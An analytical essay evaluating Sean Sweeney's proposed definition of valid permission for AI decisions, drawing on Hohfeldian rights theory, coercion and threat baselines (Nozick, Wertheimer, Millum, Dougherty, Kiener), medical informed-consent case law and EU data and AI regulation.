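# Specifying consent for AI decisions: free permission, a sound mind, and explicit or implicit agreement

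## The definition, and what permission changes

A woman tells her neighbour that he may take her bicycle to the shops, and he takes it. If he had taken it without asking, he would have wronged her, even if he returned it in better condition. Her permission is the only difference between the two cases. Philosophers and lawyers usually call such permission consent, an act by which a person releases someone else from a duty not to do something to them or their property.

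Consent can make the same difference when much more is at stake. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Consent* (2004) opens with the example of boxing. A blow to the body is a battery, a wrong for which the victim can sue, but a boxer hit during a match has no legal case even if he is badly hurt. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake", and other writers have quoted her ever since. Her examples overstate the case a little, because a dinner party differs from a break-in in many ways besides the invitation, whereas in the bicycle example only the permission changes.

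The difference between the two errands also matters for AI systems. An assistant that can send messages, move money or open files needs a rule for telling when the people it affects have agreed. Sean Sweeney, who writes about how to quantify ethics for AI systems, wrote such a rule in 2024. Under his rule, permission must be freely given by someone in their "right mind", and it may be implicit or explicit. We need a fairly exact idea of what permission changes to judge that rule.

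### A claim, a duty and a waiver

Most writers on rights describe the change using terms developed by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines them as follows. A has a *claim* that B do something (or refrain from it) if and only if B has a duty to A to do so. A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. A has a *power* if and only if A can change relations of this kind, whether A's own or someone else's.

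Before she gives permission, the woman has a claim that her neighbour leave her bicycle alone, and he owes her a matching duty. When she tells him to go ahead, she uses a power. Her claim against him and his matching duty lapse for this errand, and he gains a privilege to use the bicycle. She still owns it and keeps her claim against everyone else. If she had abandoned it, her claim would have ended against everybody, and if she had sold it, the claim would have passed to the buyer.

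Consent in this sense only removes duties. Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, contrasts it with a promise, which gives the person who makes it a new duty. So the woman can change her mind and lock up the bicycle before her neighbour reaches it, and he has no grounds for complaint unless she also promised to let him use it.

Ordinarily, only the person who holds a claim has the power to waive it. Hohfeld calls this kind of protection against other people's powers an *immunity*. If a man tells his AI assistant to read his flatmate's letters, the assistant still doesn't have the flatmate's permission.

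Whether an act harms someone is separate from whether it wrongs them. The boxer is harmed but not wronged. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die as a result, but doctors who transfused her by force would wrong her even while saving her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the medical rule is roughly that, leaving aside cases of severe danger to other people, a substantial intervention in the body of an adult who is able to decide is impermissible without her informed and voluntary consent, even when it would help her.

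Writers describe the effect of valid consent in two ways, and the difference matters for Sweeney. According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and common opinion agree almost universally that valid consent makes an impermissible act permissible. The legal theorist Dempsey describes the effect more narrowly, as meaning that the act no longer wrongs the person who consented. The narrower description seems safer. If the woman's sister owns half the bicycle, the woman's consent doesn't remove her sister's claim, and the neighbour may still do wrong by riding off.

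A person can consent to something while wishing it would not happen. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons imagines a host who invites an acquaintance to dinner out of obligation, hoping he will decline. The acquaintance comes, but he is not trespassing, because the host was willing to let him in. A person can also consent without understanding the legal effect of what he does. In Simons's other example, a football player wrongly believes that he can sue over an ordinary tackle unless he has signed a release. He still consents to the tackle by choosing to play.

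### When a yes changes nothing

People say yes at knifepoint, in delirium and by mistake, so it helps to distinguish saying yes from giving consent that takes effect. A *consent signal* is the words, gesture or conduct by which someone expresses consent. *Valid consent* is consent that lifts the duty. Ordinary speakers and legislators use "consent" for both.

Westen draws a related distinction between "factual" and "legal" consent, using rape statutes from the 1970s. Under the Canadian Criminal Code of 1970, a man committed rape if he had intercourse with a woman without her consent, or *with* her consent if he had extorted it by threats or obtained it by certain kinds of fraud. English lawmakers in 1976 wrote simply that the woman "does not consent", so the word "consent" itself had to imply freedom from threats and fraud. The two countries might well convict and acquit the same men, but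 a woman who agreed because of threats would count as consenting only under the Canadian law.

The ambiguity can do harm. Westen recounts how a grand jury in Austin, Texas, dismissed a rape charge against an armed burglar because the woman had agreed, at knifepoint, to submit if he put on a condom. The jurors took her words for consent, but on any sensible account of validity, those words did not release the man from any obligation.

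A person can appear to consent without giving even invalid consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives an example in which Daria thinks she is proposing to kiss Ezra, while Ezra thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough. He answers yes. His answer sounds like consent, but he has not consented to a kiss at all, because he was answering a different question.

Theorists also disagree about whether consent requires a signal. Simons holds that willingness is enough in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as battery and trespass. In his example, Bob tells a friend at a party that he would love to kiss Aya. Aya, unaware of this, walks up and kisses him on a dare. Simons thinks she behaves badly but commits no battery, since Bob was willing. Other theorists treat consent as a communication, and on their view Bob's private wish gives Aya no permission. The question matters less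 for an AI system choosing what to do than for a court looking back, since the system has only signals to go on when it chooses. In the opposite case, a person reasonably but mistakenly believes that the other has consented. Simons reports that most American courts do not hold that person liable, under a doctrine called "apparent consent".

Bioethicists usually give three conditions for valid consent. The consent must be voluntary, meaning the person decides free of coercion and other controlling influence. The person must understand, or have had a fair chance to understand, the relevant facts. And the person must have the capacity to make this particular decision when it comes up. In medicine, "informed consent" is shorthand for all three conditions.

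The conditions apply less strictly to refusals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent, a "no" to an intervention in the body often stands even when the patient lacks the capacity or the information to give a valid "yes". Hohfeld's scheme explains why. A "yes" has to meet a standard because it changes a duty that existed before anyone spoke, whereas a "no" leaves that duty in place.

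### Sweeney's conscience calculator

Sweeney's definition comes from a longer proposal for keeping an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do most of what people can do) within moral limits while it pursues its goals. He had been building an "ethics calculator" to add up the value that an action creates or destroys, but he became uneasy about what it could recommend. If every wrong has a finite weight, then torturing one person counts as right if it brings enough happy people into existence, which went against Sweeney's conscience. He would also rather pinch any number of people lightly than let one person die. So he proposed a "conscience calculator" to limit what the ethics calculator could recommend.

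The calculator uses a list of conscience breaches, which are acts and omissions that an ideal conscience would object to. Sweeney drew up the list largely by consulting his own moral feelings, and with later additions it has more than seventy entries. The AGI is meant to think up several ways of reaching its goal, then work out which breaches each would involve and how heavy they are. It takes a path with no significant risk of a breach or, if there isn't one, the path with the lowest total weight. Suppose a man asks such a system to raise some money. It could sell his old camera, as he has suggested, or his flatmate's camera, or a broken camera that it describes as working. Selling the flatmate's camera would involve stealing and selling the broken one would involve lying, so it sells the man's old camera.

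Weights alone would bring back the problem of the pinches, so Sweeney also sorts breaches into ranks, which he calls lexical levels. The term comes from dictionary ordering, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Trivial breaches are at level −1, and he gives them negligible weight. Level 0 includes lying, stealing, causing inconvenience and dozens more. Level 1 includes murder, torture, child abuse and the extinction of humanity. No number of level 0 breaches can outweigh one at level 1. If *w*₁ and *w*₀ are an option's total weights at levels 1 and 0, then option X ranks ahead of option Y whenever *w*₁(X) < *w*₁(Y), and *w*₀ counts only when *w*₁(X) = *w*₁(Y).

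Sweeney knows that the border between the levels is uncertain, so he proposes dividing a pain's weight between them according to one's confidence. If one is 55 percent confident that an hour of pain at level 5 counts as "major", 55 percent of its weight goes to level 1 and 45 percent to level 0. He thinks this makes the border diffuse, but it does so only when every option carries some level 1 weight. An option with a 1 percent share at level 1 still loses to an option with none, just as it would with a 99 percent share. Sweeney's own example for milder pain has a 1 percent share at level 1.

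### What he means by permission

Sweeney added a definition of permission to the post on 13 September 2024, in a glossary at the end; the first version had none. Permission is freely given when the person is "not under threat of force" and is not "having relevant information intentionally withheld". Being in one's right mind means "having a healthy mental state, sane and rational", as opposed to being in extreme distress or a chemically altered state in which one "isn't thinking very straight". His examples of people who might not be in their right mind include someone very upset over a breakup, someone having a panic attack, people who are drunk, high or short of sleep, and people with concussion, dementia, schizophrenia, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

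Sweeney's definition includes some form of the three standard conditions for consent. "Freely given" covers voluntariness and information, and "right mind" stands in for capacity, but the fit is loose. Sweeney defines "freely given" by whether another person makes threats or withholds information, so someone who has misunderstood the facts can still give permission freely. "Right mind" concerns the general state of the person who agrees more than the particular decision they face.

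Three definitions of rights violations make use of these terms:

- A violation of the right to body integrity is doing something physical to someone's body, or threatening to, without their freely given "right mind" permission, "either implicit or explicit".
- A violation of the right to life is killing someone without permission of that same kind.
- A violation of the right to property is doing something to someone's property without their freely given "right mind" permission, or using threats against their rights to limit what they do with it.

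In each case the act must be intentional or negligent, and proportional self-defence is an exception. Sweeney illustrates implicit permission with two examples. We may assume that an unconscious person wants to stay alive unless they have agreed otherwise in writing, and we can infer permission, or its absence, from norms such as not making much noise late at night.

### Where permission changes the result

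Permission removes a breach of property rights altogether. Sweeney lists stealing at level 0 and equates it with violating someone's property rights. If the flatmate has agreed to the sale of his camera, he has simply waived his claim, and there is no property violation for the calculator to weigh.

Killing is different because permission lowers the act's rank but doesn't stop it being a breach. Intentionally killing a human, which Sweeney glosses as violating their right to life, is at level 1. Killing a human "as requested in an assisted suicide" is at level 0, in the same entry as killing in self-defence. A person who validly asks to die has waived their claim, so on Sweeney's definition killing them no longer violates their right to life. The act still has a weight as a breach, and the AGI should avoid it if it can.

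Some theorists of criminal law hold similar views, though the position may look inconsistent. Bergelson, in *The Right to Be Hurt*, argues that valid consent to bodily harm should count as at least a partial justification, because the usual offence includes a violation of the victim's rights and the consensual one does not. Anything else bad about the injury still counts against it. Dempsey's narrower description of consent allows the same result, since the act does not wrong the person who asked for it but there may still be other reasons against it. A reader who holds that people may dispose of their own lives as they please will want those other reasons to carry no weight, and Sweeney does not argue the point.

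Valid permission lowers a killing from level 1 to level 0, so a great deal depends on the validity conditions. The entry for assisted suicide has only the word "requested", with no mention of a right mind. Suppose a man makes the request in the first week after his wife has left him. The entry alone would put his killing at level 0. Under the definition of the right to life, his permission may well be invalid, which would keep the killing at level 1. Sweeney surely intends the second reading. The judgement about the man's state of mind then determines whether the act is classed with lying and stealing at level 0 or with murder and torture at level 1.

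Other entries in the list use different words for permission. Putting a person's life at major risk is a level 1 breach when it happens "against their will", and Sweeney defines violence as anything that causes "unwanted" physical pain. But wanting something differs from permitting it, as the host with the dull guest found. A patient who holds out her arm for an injection permits the pain but does not want it, so by the glossary's literal definition the nurse is violent towards her.

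The definitions are inconsistent in other ways too. The property definition omits the phrase "implicit or explicit", which appears in the definitions for life and body. The definition of stealing includes the phrase but doesn't require the permission to be freely given or to come from someone in their right mind. Under these definitions, a robber whose victim hands over her wallet at gunpoint has violated her right to property but, if her yes counts as explicit permission, has not stolen from her. Since Sweeney treats stealing and violating property rights as the same breach, he most likely meant all the conditions to apply to both.

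A larger gap is that Sweeney defines a violation of body integrity but never lists it as a breach in its own right. An AGI that cut a sleeping man's hair would cause him no pain, so the act would have to fall under a related breach such as disrespect. Sweeney does allow for wrongs that combine listed ones, but it is still odd to omit violating a person's body from a list that includes failing to stop someone else from violating a person's rights.

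The calculator also has no weights yet, because Sweeney left the formulas for a later post. Without them, it cannot rank two breaches on the same level. In the case of the man who wants his flatmate's letters read, reading them would be stealing, because information counts as property in Sweeney's glossary. But if the purchase agreement made the AI the man's property, its refusal would violate his property rights. Both breaches are at level 0, and the post gives no way to tell which is heavier.

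All this is Sweeney's own work, and he calls his list a first draft. It is not an accepted standard, and it drew little discussion. Nearly all the comments are an exchange between Sweeney and one anonymous critic. The draft is useful because it brings together conditions that philosophers, doctors and courts have mostly examined separately, and states them precisely enough to test.

Each condition in Sweeney's definition can be too loose or too strict. A condition that is too loose accepts consent that should not count, so the system does to a person what it had a duty not to do. One that is too strict rejects consent that should count, so a person who is tired, grieving or ill loses the power to lend a bicycle or accept a treatment. Evaluating the definition means finding which of these mistakes each part makes, and in what cases.

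## Freely given: threats, pressure and offers

Sweeney defines permission as freely given only while the person is "not under threat of force". He presumably had cases like robbery in mind. A robber points a gun at a man and says "Your money or your life!", and the man hands over his wallet. The man has agreed, in a sense, and chosen sensibly. But as Millum points out in *Consent Under Pressure* (2013), the man's agreement does not change who owns the money.

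Patients also agree to surgery because they will die without it, and nobody thinks that makes their consent invalid. Both the patient and the man with the wallet say yes to avoid death, so we need another way to tell the two cases apart.

### How a threat defeats consent

A person makes a proposal when he makes what he will do depend on someone else's answer. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other person worse off than a baseline, which is roughly the position she would be in, or ought to be in, without the proposal. The threat invalidates her consent if she agrees in order to avoid that result.

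Let *b* be how well off someone is at the baseline, *r* how well off she will be if she refuses, and *a* how well off she will be if she agrees. In the robbery, *r* < *a* < *b*, since losing a wallet is better than dying and worse than keeping both wallet and life. If a buyer offers a woman a good price for her bicycle, *r* = *b* < *a*, because refusing leaves her where she was. It is rational to agree in both cases, since *a* is greater than *r*, so to tell a threat from an offer we have to compare these outcomes with *b* as well as with each other.

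According to Millum, a low *r* matters to validity because someone making a threat, such as a robber with a gun, takes control of a decision that belongs to the victim. On this view, the robber has in effect made the decision, even though the victim says the words.

To invalidate consent, a threat must also be the reason the person agreed. In *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, Dougherty (2020) imagines that we invite our father to stay for a holiday because we want to see him. Before he arrives, he becomes paranoid that we will back out and threatens to destroy our childhood possessions if we do. The threat is upsetting, but we still let him stay because we want to see him, so he is not trespassing when he arrives. Sweeney's wording doesn't require the threat to be the reason for the consent. Read literally, it implies that a woman hiding from a violent former husband cannot validly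 lend her neighbour a bicycle, because she is under constant threat of force.

### Two baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic account of the baseline in his essay *Coercion* (1969). He compared the result of refusing with the "normal or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what we would predict or what morality requires, and Nozick knew that these can differ. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with what we would predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

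In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer defines both the baseline and coercion itself in moral terms. The baseline is what the person has a right to from whoever makes the proposal. A proposal coerces her if making it was wrong and it leaves her no reasonable alternative to agreeing.

| Proposal | Nozick | Wertheimer |
|---|---|---|
| A robber: "Your money or your life!" | Threat: the man would otherwise have kept both | Threat: he has a right to both |
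| A blackmailer: "Pay me or I'll tell your wife about the affair" | Threat, if the blackmailer would otherwise have kept quiet | Threat only if the man has a right to his silence |
| An employer to a crane driver: "Take an alcohol test or lose your job" | Threat: she would otherwise have kept her job | No threat, if the employer may dismiss drivers who refuse |
| The same employer: "Let me read your private messages or lose your job" | Threat, for the same reason | Threat: he may not dismiss her for that |
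| A surgeon: "Without this operation you will die" | No threat: the disease would have killed the patient anyway | No threat: the surgeon withholds nothing that she owes |

The two employer cases show why a test of validity needs the moral baseline. Both proposals are threats on Nozick's account, but only the demand for private messages seems to invalidate the driver's consent. In Dougherty's similar case, a coach threatens to drop a player who refuses a steroids test. The player's consent is valid because the coach has the right to drop him, and it would be valid even if the player mistakenly believed otherwise. In Millum's example, a woman tells her idle boyfriend that she will leave him unless he pays rent. He might find a break-up far worse than a broken nose, but she has the right to leave him and no right to hit him, so she is entitled to the rent he pays.

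The surgeon might instead agree to operate only if the patient signs over his house. If she has a duty to treat him, this proposal is a threat on either account, because refusing it leaves him without something she owes him. If she owes him nothing, it is an offer by Wertheimer's baseline, even if it is greedy.

The moral baseline requires us to settle what people owe each other before we can say who has coerced whom. This is difficult in cases of blackmail. If a blackmailer is free to tell a man's wife his secret, and the man is free to give away his money, it is hard to say why his payment is not simply the price of a favour. This problem is known as the paradox of blackmail. Some theorists reply that it can be wrong to threaten to do something even if one is free to do it. That seems right, but the reply needs an account of which threats are wrong.

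### Where "force" is too narrow and too wide

"Threat of force" leaves out many kinds of pressure. The blackmailer uses no force, and neither does the employer who wants to read private messages. A police officer who threatens to lose a driver's paperwork unless she lets him search her phone abuses his authority without using force. A kidnapper who holds a man's daughter uses force, but doesn't threaten the man himself with it. Sweeney seems to have noticed part of the gap, because his separate definition of a property violation also covers threats against someone's other property. But the glossary entry for freely given permission doesn't mention such threats.

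The phrase is also too broad. A nightclub doorman who threatens to throw a guest out unless the guest agrees to a search is threatening force. But if the doorman is allowed to remove guests who refuse, the guest's consent to the search is valid.

On Millum's view, a threat invalidates consent only if it is both illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. To illustrate a threat that is wrongful but too weak, he imagines a robber who says only "Your money or I mock you!" We would expect her victim to resist, and it would be strange for him to claim later that she had forced him to pay. Millum also cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, an American case from 1962 in which a husband tried to escape a contract because his wife had threatened to publicise his affair. The court held that a threat of embarrassment was not enough to control his will. So a blackmail victim's consent may be valid even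 if the threat was illegitimate.

Unlike Millum's principle, Dougherty's sets no threshold for how strong a threat must be. Millum's threshold protects people who deal with the timid but leaves the timid less protected. Dougherty suggests in a note that some defective consent may make a wrong less grave without removing it, and that idea seems to fit weak threats.

### When someone else makes the threat

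So far the person making the threat has also been the one who receives the consent, apart from the kidnapper, who might want the ransom sent anywhere. Sweeney's wording doesn't distinguish the two roles. Much of the dispute over whether it should is about one case of Millum's. A man threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo at a certain parlour. She explains this to the tattooist, who can't prevent the beating, and tells him that she would rather he tattooed her than did anything else. Under Sweeney's definition, tattooing her would violate her right to body integrity because she is under threat of force, but most people think the tattooist may go ahead.

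Millum agrees that he may, but denies that her consent is valid. The coercer has taken over her decision just as a robber would, and it makes no difference who holds the needle. In a second case Millum gives to support this, a coercer forces a woman to give $500 to an innocent man, who puts it in his mattress. When she escapes the coercer and asks for the money back, surely the man should return it, whereas the money would be his if her consent had been valid.

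In Millum's view, the recipient may act on invalid consent of this kind if and only if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, one that both would reach if each took the other's position as seriously as their own. Suppose the coercer will beat the woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100, and the buyer needs a bicycle and can't afford to give away $100. She would prefer a gift of the money to a sale, and a sale to the beating. The buyer would prefer a sale to no deal (which means the beating), and no deal to the gift. They should agree on the sale because the beating is too bad for her and he can't afford the gift.

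Franklin Miller and Wertheimer hold that consent can be valid even when a third party's threat prompts it. In their example, a pimp will beat a woman unless she earns $500 that evening, and a client pays her $100 for sex. They think her consent is valid even if the client knows about the threat. Millum replies that the client could simply give her the $100, and that if he knows of the threat and uses it to get sex instead, he coerces her too. I think Millum is right about the client, but his reply doesn't settle the tattoo case.

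Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, thinks that the tattooist has valid consent. The woman can't reasonably resent him or ask him to apologise, as she could if he had wronged her. Her request is also what makes the tattoo permissible, since he could not tattoo her against her will even to spare her the beating. Millum's joint decision does everything that valid consent does, so Kiener sees no reason to call it something else. For Kiener, coercion invalidates consent only when the recipient *obtains* the consent by coercion, and he can do so in three ways:

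- He makes the threat himself or works with the person who does.
- He exploits the threat, for instance by charging five times the usual price for the tattoo.
- He refuses the victim a way out that would cost him little. In one version of the case the coercer is a great admirer of the tattooist, who could end the threat with a phone call and doesn't.

Overcharging makes the woman's consent to the price invalid but not her consent to the tattoo, which she would have asked for anyway. *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver, 2021) defends a similar view, that the victim's consent is valid if her options include all those the recipient has a duty to offer her and none that he has a duty to withhold because it would reduce her autonomy.

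Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, adds a case that any theory has to allow for. A man hires a bodyguard only because someone has threatened him, but he still owes her the fee. Enoch's explanation is that we always consent to one thing *rather than* another, and that the relevant alternative depends on what people already had a right to from each other. The bodyguard never owed the man free protection, so it is fair for her to offer him the choice of paying her or going unguarded. A simpler explanation may be that nobody threatened to punish him for declining to hire her, whereas the tattooed woman faces a penalty for refusing the thing she agrees to.

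*Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) raises a difficulty for the view that such consent is fully valid. It compares two cases in which a coercer threatens to kill a woman. In the first, he will kill her unless she has sex with another man, who overhears the threat. In the second, he will kill her unless she *agrees* to have sex with that man. In that case, agreeing is enough to save her life, and the man would wrong her terribly if he then had sex with her. Bajaj and Tomlin accept that in the first case the man may have sex with her if she asks him to. But the cases differ only in what the sex would prevent, and consequences of that kind don't usually decide whether consent is valid.

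Bajaj and Tomlin conclude that her consent in the first case is only partly valid. It weakens the man's duty without removing it, and the need to save her life outweighs the duty that remains, so he acts permissibly but still wrongs her. Kiener's point about apologies counts against this in the tattoo case, where it's hard to see how the tattooist has wronged her. His point is less convincing when the act is sex, and I suspect that intuitions about validity here depend on how serious the act is.

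Sweeney treats permission as either present or absent, but his calculator could allow for partly valid consent because it already weighs breaches. The disagreement matters less for a system deciding what to do than for a theorist. Suppose a woman tells her bank's AI assistant to send $500 to a stranger because her former partner will hurt her otherwise. On all these views, it matters what she wants and whether the assistant could easily offer her something better, such as a call to the police or a delay that looks like a technical fault, and the bank may not charge her extra for the rush.

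### When the person does not know what refusal would bring

In these examples everyone knows what will happen after a refusal, but usually people don't. A threat may be a bluff, or the person making it may leave it vague so that he can deny it later. Dougherty discusses a man who threatens to spin the cylinder of a revolver loaded with one bullet and fire at his victim unless she consents. Even he doesn't know whether she would be shot if she refused.

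Dougherty's answer is the Subjective Principle. One person's consent to another is invalid if three conditions hold: she believes, at least to some degree, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing; the penalty would be illegitimate; and this belief causes her to consent. A man forced to dance at gunpoint is no freer if the gun turns out to be empty. The principle describes one way consent can fail and allows for others.

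Surprisingly, it can invalidate consent even when the recipient has done nothing. Suppose Leo emails his new flatmate Ally to ask whether he can use her bread machine while she is on a retreat. She replies that she doesn't usually lend her things, but that flatmates bullied her the last time she refused, so he can have it. She then goes out of contact, so Leo can't reassure her. Dougherty thinks that Leo lacks her valid consent even though he has behaved perfectly, and that he would also lack it if she had sent the email without his asking.

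Dougherty argues that fear can invalidate consent even when the recipient has no specific evidence of it. In a real case, Victor Burnham threatened his wife Rebecca with violence unless she flagged down passing motorists and solicited sex from them. If she acted so well that a motorist had no reason to suspect anything, he might be blameless, but her consent would hardly be valid. Dougherty compares the motorist to a guest who innocently leaves a party in a leather jacket that looks just like his own, down to the wear, but still belongs to someone else.

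The principle is hard on recipients, as Dougherty admits. Renzo (2022) explains in *Defective Normative Powers* that consent is supposed to let people on both sides pursue their plans without becoming victims or wrongdoers. Someone who can't tell whether he has permission risks becoming a wrongdoer whenever he acts as if he does. I think Dougherty is right about Rebecca Burnham, but his principle fits awkwardly with the tattoo case. It makes the woman's consent invalid, yet Bajaj and Tomlin list a later paper of his among those that treat consent under a third party's threat as valid.

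An AI system can fairly easily reduce the pressure on people it asks for consent. A tenant who gets a message from her landlord's software asking to install a sensor may agree because she fears losing her lease, although nobody has threatened her. The software can't detect her fear, but it can tell her that nothing will happen if she refuses, provided that this is true.

### Offers, need and dependence

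A person can refuse an offer and be no worse off, so a condition about threats never applies to offers. Some offers are still troubling. Kiener discusses Wertheimer's example of a stranded driver and a man who will tow his car only for an extortionate $200. Wertheimer thinks the driver may well give valid permission to tow the car, since he knows his options and the man did not coerce him. Even if his permission is valid, the driver may not owe the full $200.

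This seems better than declaring the whole agreement void. If desperate need invalidated consent, the stranded driver could not validly agree to a tow, and the dying patient could not validly agree to surgery. A rule meant to protect people in need would prevent them from agreeing to the help they need.

An offer can carry an unstated threat when it comes from someone with power over us. In Dougherty's example, a boss offers an employee an undeserved benefit at work in return for sex. She has no right to the benefit, so refusing seems to leave her no worse off. But she may reasonably infer that a boss who breaks the rules to get sex might also break them to punish her for refusing. If that fear leads her to agree, her consent is invalid under the Subjective Principle, even if he sincerely thought he was proposing a fair exchange.

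Under European data protection law, this kind of pressure can make consent unfree even without a threat. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether it was must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Under Recital 43, part of the explanatory text before the articles, consent should not justify the use of data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides, particularly when one of them is a public authority. Consent is also presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to separate uses where that would be appropriate.

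If a torch app won't open until the user shares her contacts, this is most likely an offer on either philosopher's baseline, because she had no right to the app. Under the GDPR her consent is suspect, because the app doesn't need her contacts to work as a torch. The legal test has the advantage that a company can apply it to millions of users without asking what each of them feared. But it also rejects the consent of a user who would happily trade her contacts for a torch. The test is too strict in her case, but the mistake is small because the company can still offer her the torch without requiring her contacts.

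A more capable AI system would have a kind of power that neither test was designed for. A babysitter who knows a child well can predict what he will say he wants if she shows him the park first, or the bath first. She has to show him one of them first, and her choice will shape his answer, so it's hard to see how she could let him decide. A system that predicted adults equally well would be in the same position with all of us, even if its aims were good. It could produce any sign of agreement we told it to look for, perhaps without trying to. Equal power would remove the problem, but it isn't always possible. Without it, the weaker party needs time, a real chance to change her mind, and someone else to complain to, so that less depends on a single yes.

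### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation gets a person to agree by influencing how they decide, without making refusal any worse. Sweeney's condition doesn't cover a system that waits until a lonely man is at his lowest and then asks for access to his savings. Lies and withheld facts belong under Sweeney's other requirement, about information.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or that have this effect without the provider intending it. The ban covers techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Article 5 also bans systems that distort behaviour, intentionally or not, by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic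 situation. Both bans apply only where the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act regulates products, and this harm threshold is not a test of consent. A system that manipulates someone into lending a bicycle falls outside the bans, but the lack of significant harm does not make the permission any more freely given.

Persuasion doesn't have to be manipulative. Someone who gives to a charity after hearing a good argument has given consent as valid as any. But the number of donations doesn't show whether people were moved by good arguments or by pressure that exploited a weakness. So if an AI system could make people much more likely to say yes, a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence that they agreed freely, especially when the system was asking permission for its own actions.

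### A reworded condition

"Not under threat of force" could be replaced with something like this. A person gives permission freely only if:

- she does not give it because she believes or suspects that someone would penalise her for refusing, in a way that would wrong her or somebody else; and
- nobody has got it from her by impairing or bypassing her ability to weigh the choice.

The system would also follow two rules. If the system, or whoever runs it, controls something she depends on, it should treat her consent as doubtful until she knows she can refuse without penalty. If the threat comes from a third party, the system may still do what she asks, provided it can't reasonably offer her a better option and takes nothing extra for itself. It should still count the act as a breach, but give it less weight.

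This wording covers the kidnapper and the employer who wants to read messages, and it allows the woman in hiding to give valid consent to lending her bicycle. But it is too strict about small threats. In one of Millum's cases, a sixteen-year-old joins an epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer because his mother will be angry if he doesn't. If her anger would be at all unfair to him, the first clause makes his consent invalid, though Millum thinks he could probably resist her. We could exempt threats that a reasonable person would resist, but then an unusually timid person would lose protection against someone who knows how timid she is.

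Blackmail remains unsettled, because the clause applies only if telling the wife would wrong the husband, and people disagree about that. The stranded driver's promise of $200 passes both clauses, so they are too loose if Wertheimer's doubts about the price are right. Mixed motives may be the hardest case. Millum describes a woman in rural Nigeria who tells researchers that she must ask her husband before joining a study of high blood pressure. She returns the next day willing to take part. She may have wanted to join all along and asked him as a matter of course, or she may be afraid of him. The first clause contains the word "because", so whether her consent is free depends on her reason for agreeing. The researchers could try to find out, but if her husband is violent, their questions might put her in more danger.

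## Freely given: withheld information and deception

Unlike a threat, which makes refusing worse, a lie leaves a person's options as they were but changes what she believes about them. Sweeney deals with beliefs in the second half of his definition, under which nobody gives permission freely while "having relevant information intentionally withheld". Suppose the woman who lent her neighbour her bicycle for a trip to the shops later learns that the shops were sixty miles away. On Sweeney's wording, whether he had her permission depends on whether the distance was relevant, whether he kept quiet about it on purpose, and whether keeping quiet counts as withholding.

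### Relevant to whom?

Nobody can disclose every fact about an action, so a rule about information has to specify which facts matter. Courts have done much of this in cases about medical treatment.

Under a *professional standard*, a doctor must disclose what responsible doctors ordinarily disclose. English courts applied a version of it for decades, most notably in *Sidaway* (1985). A doctor who kept quiet about a risk was generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Doctors can follow this rule easily, but it lets the profession seeking consent decide what patients need to know.

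An American federal appeals court rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, aged nineteen, had back surgery without being told by his surgeon that about one patient in a hundred is left paralysed. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more so than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The court adopted what is called the *reasonable-person standard*, under which a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant.

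Britain's Supreme Court went a little further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and women with diabetes have a 9 to 10 percent chance that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small, and that most women told about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

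The obstetrician left the fact out because she expected it to change the patient's decision. That expectation is very strong evidence that the fact was relevant.

A pure *individual-patient standard* would require a doctor to disclose whatever the particular patient would have found important, even if nobody could have guessed it. Suppose a violinist is considering an operation with a one in a thousand risk of a numb fingertip, which surgeons rarely mention and most patients would ignore. If she has told the surgeon that she plays, he must warn her under *Montgomery*, but probably not under a professional standard. If she hasn't told him and he had no reason to ask, only the individual standard requires a warning. That standard fits the purpose of consent best, because the hand at risk is hers. But the surgeon can't reliably comply with it, and a patient who has had a bad result can always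 say that she would have cared about the risk.

Sweeney's word "relevant" could mean any of these, and the choice matters for AI systems already in use. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist checking the result. According to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells the patients that an AI system has analysed the X-ray or how often it makes mistakes. Under a professional standard, this would be acceptable if it is normal practice. A reasonable patient would probably want to know, because a missed case means untreated tuberculosis. But Brown and Yamoah also point out that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems, so we can only guess what they would want.

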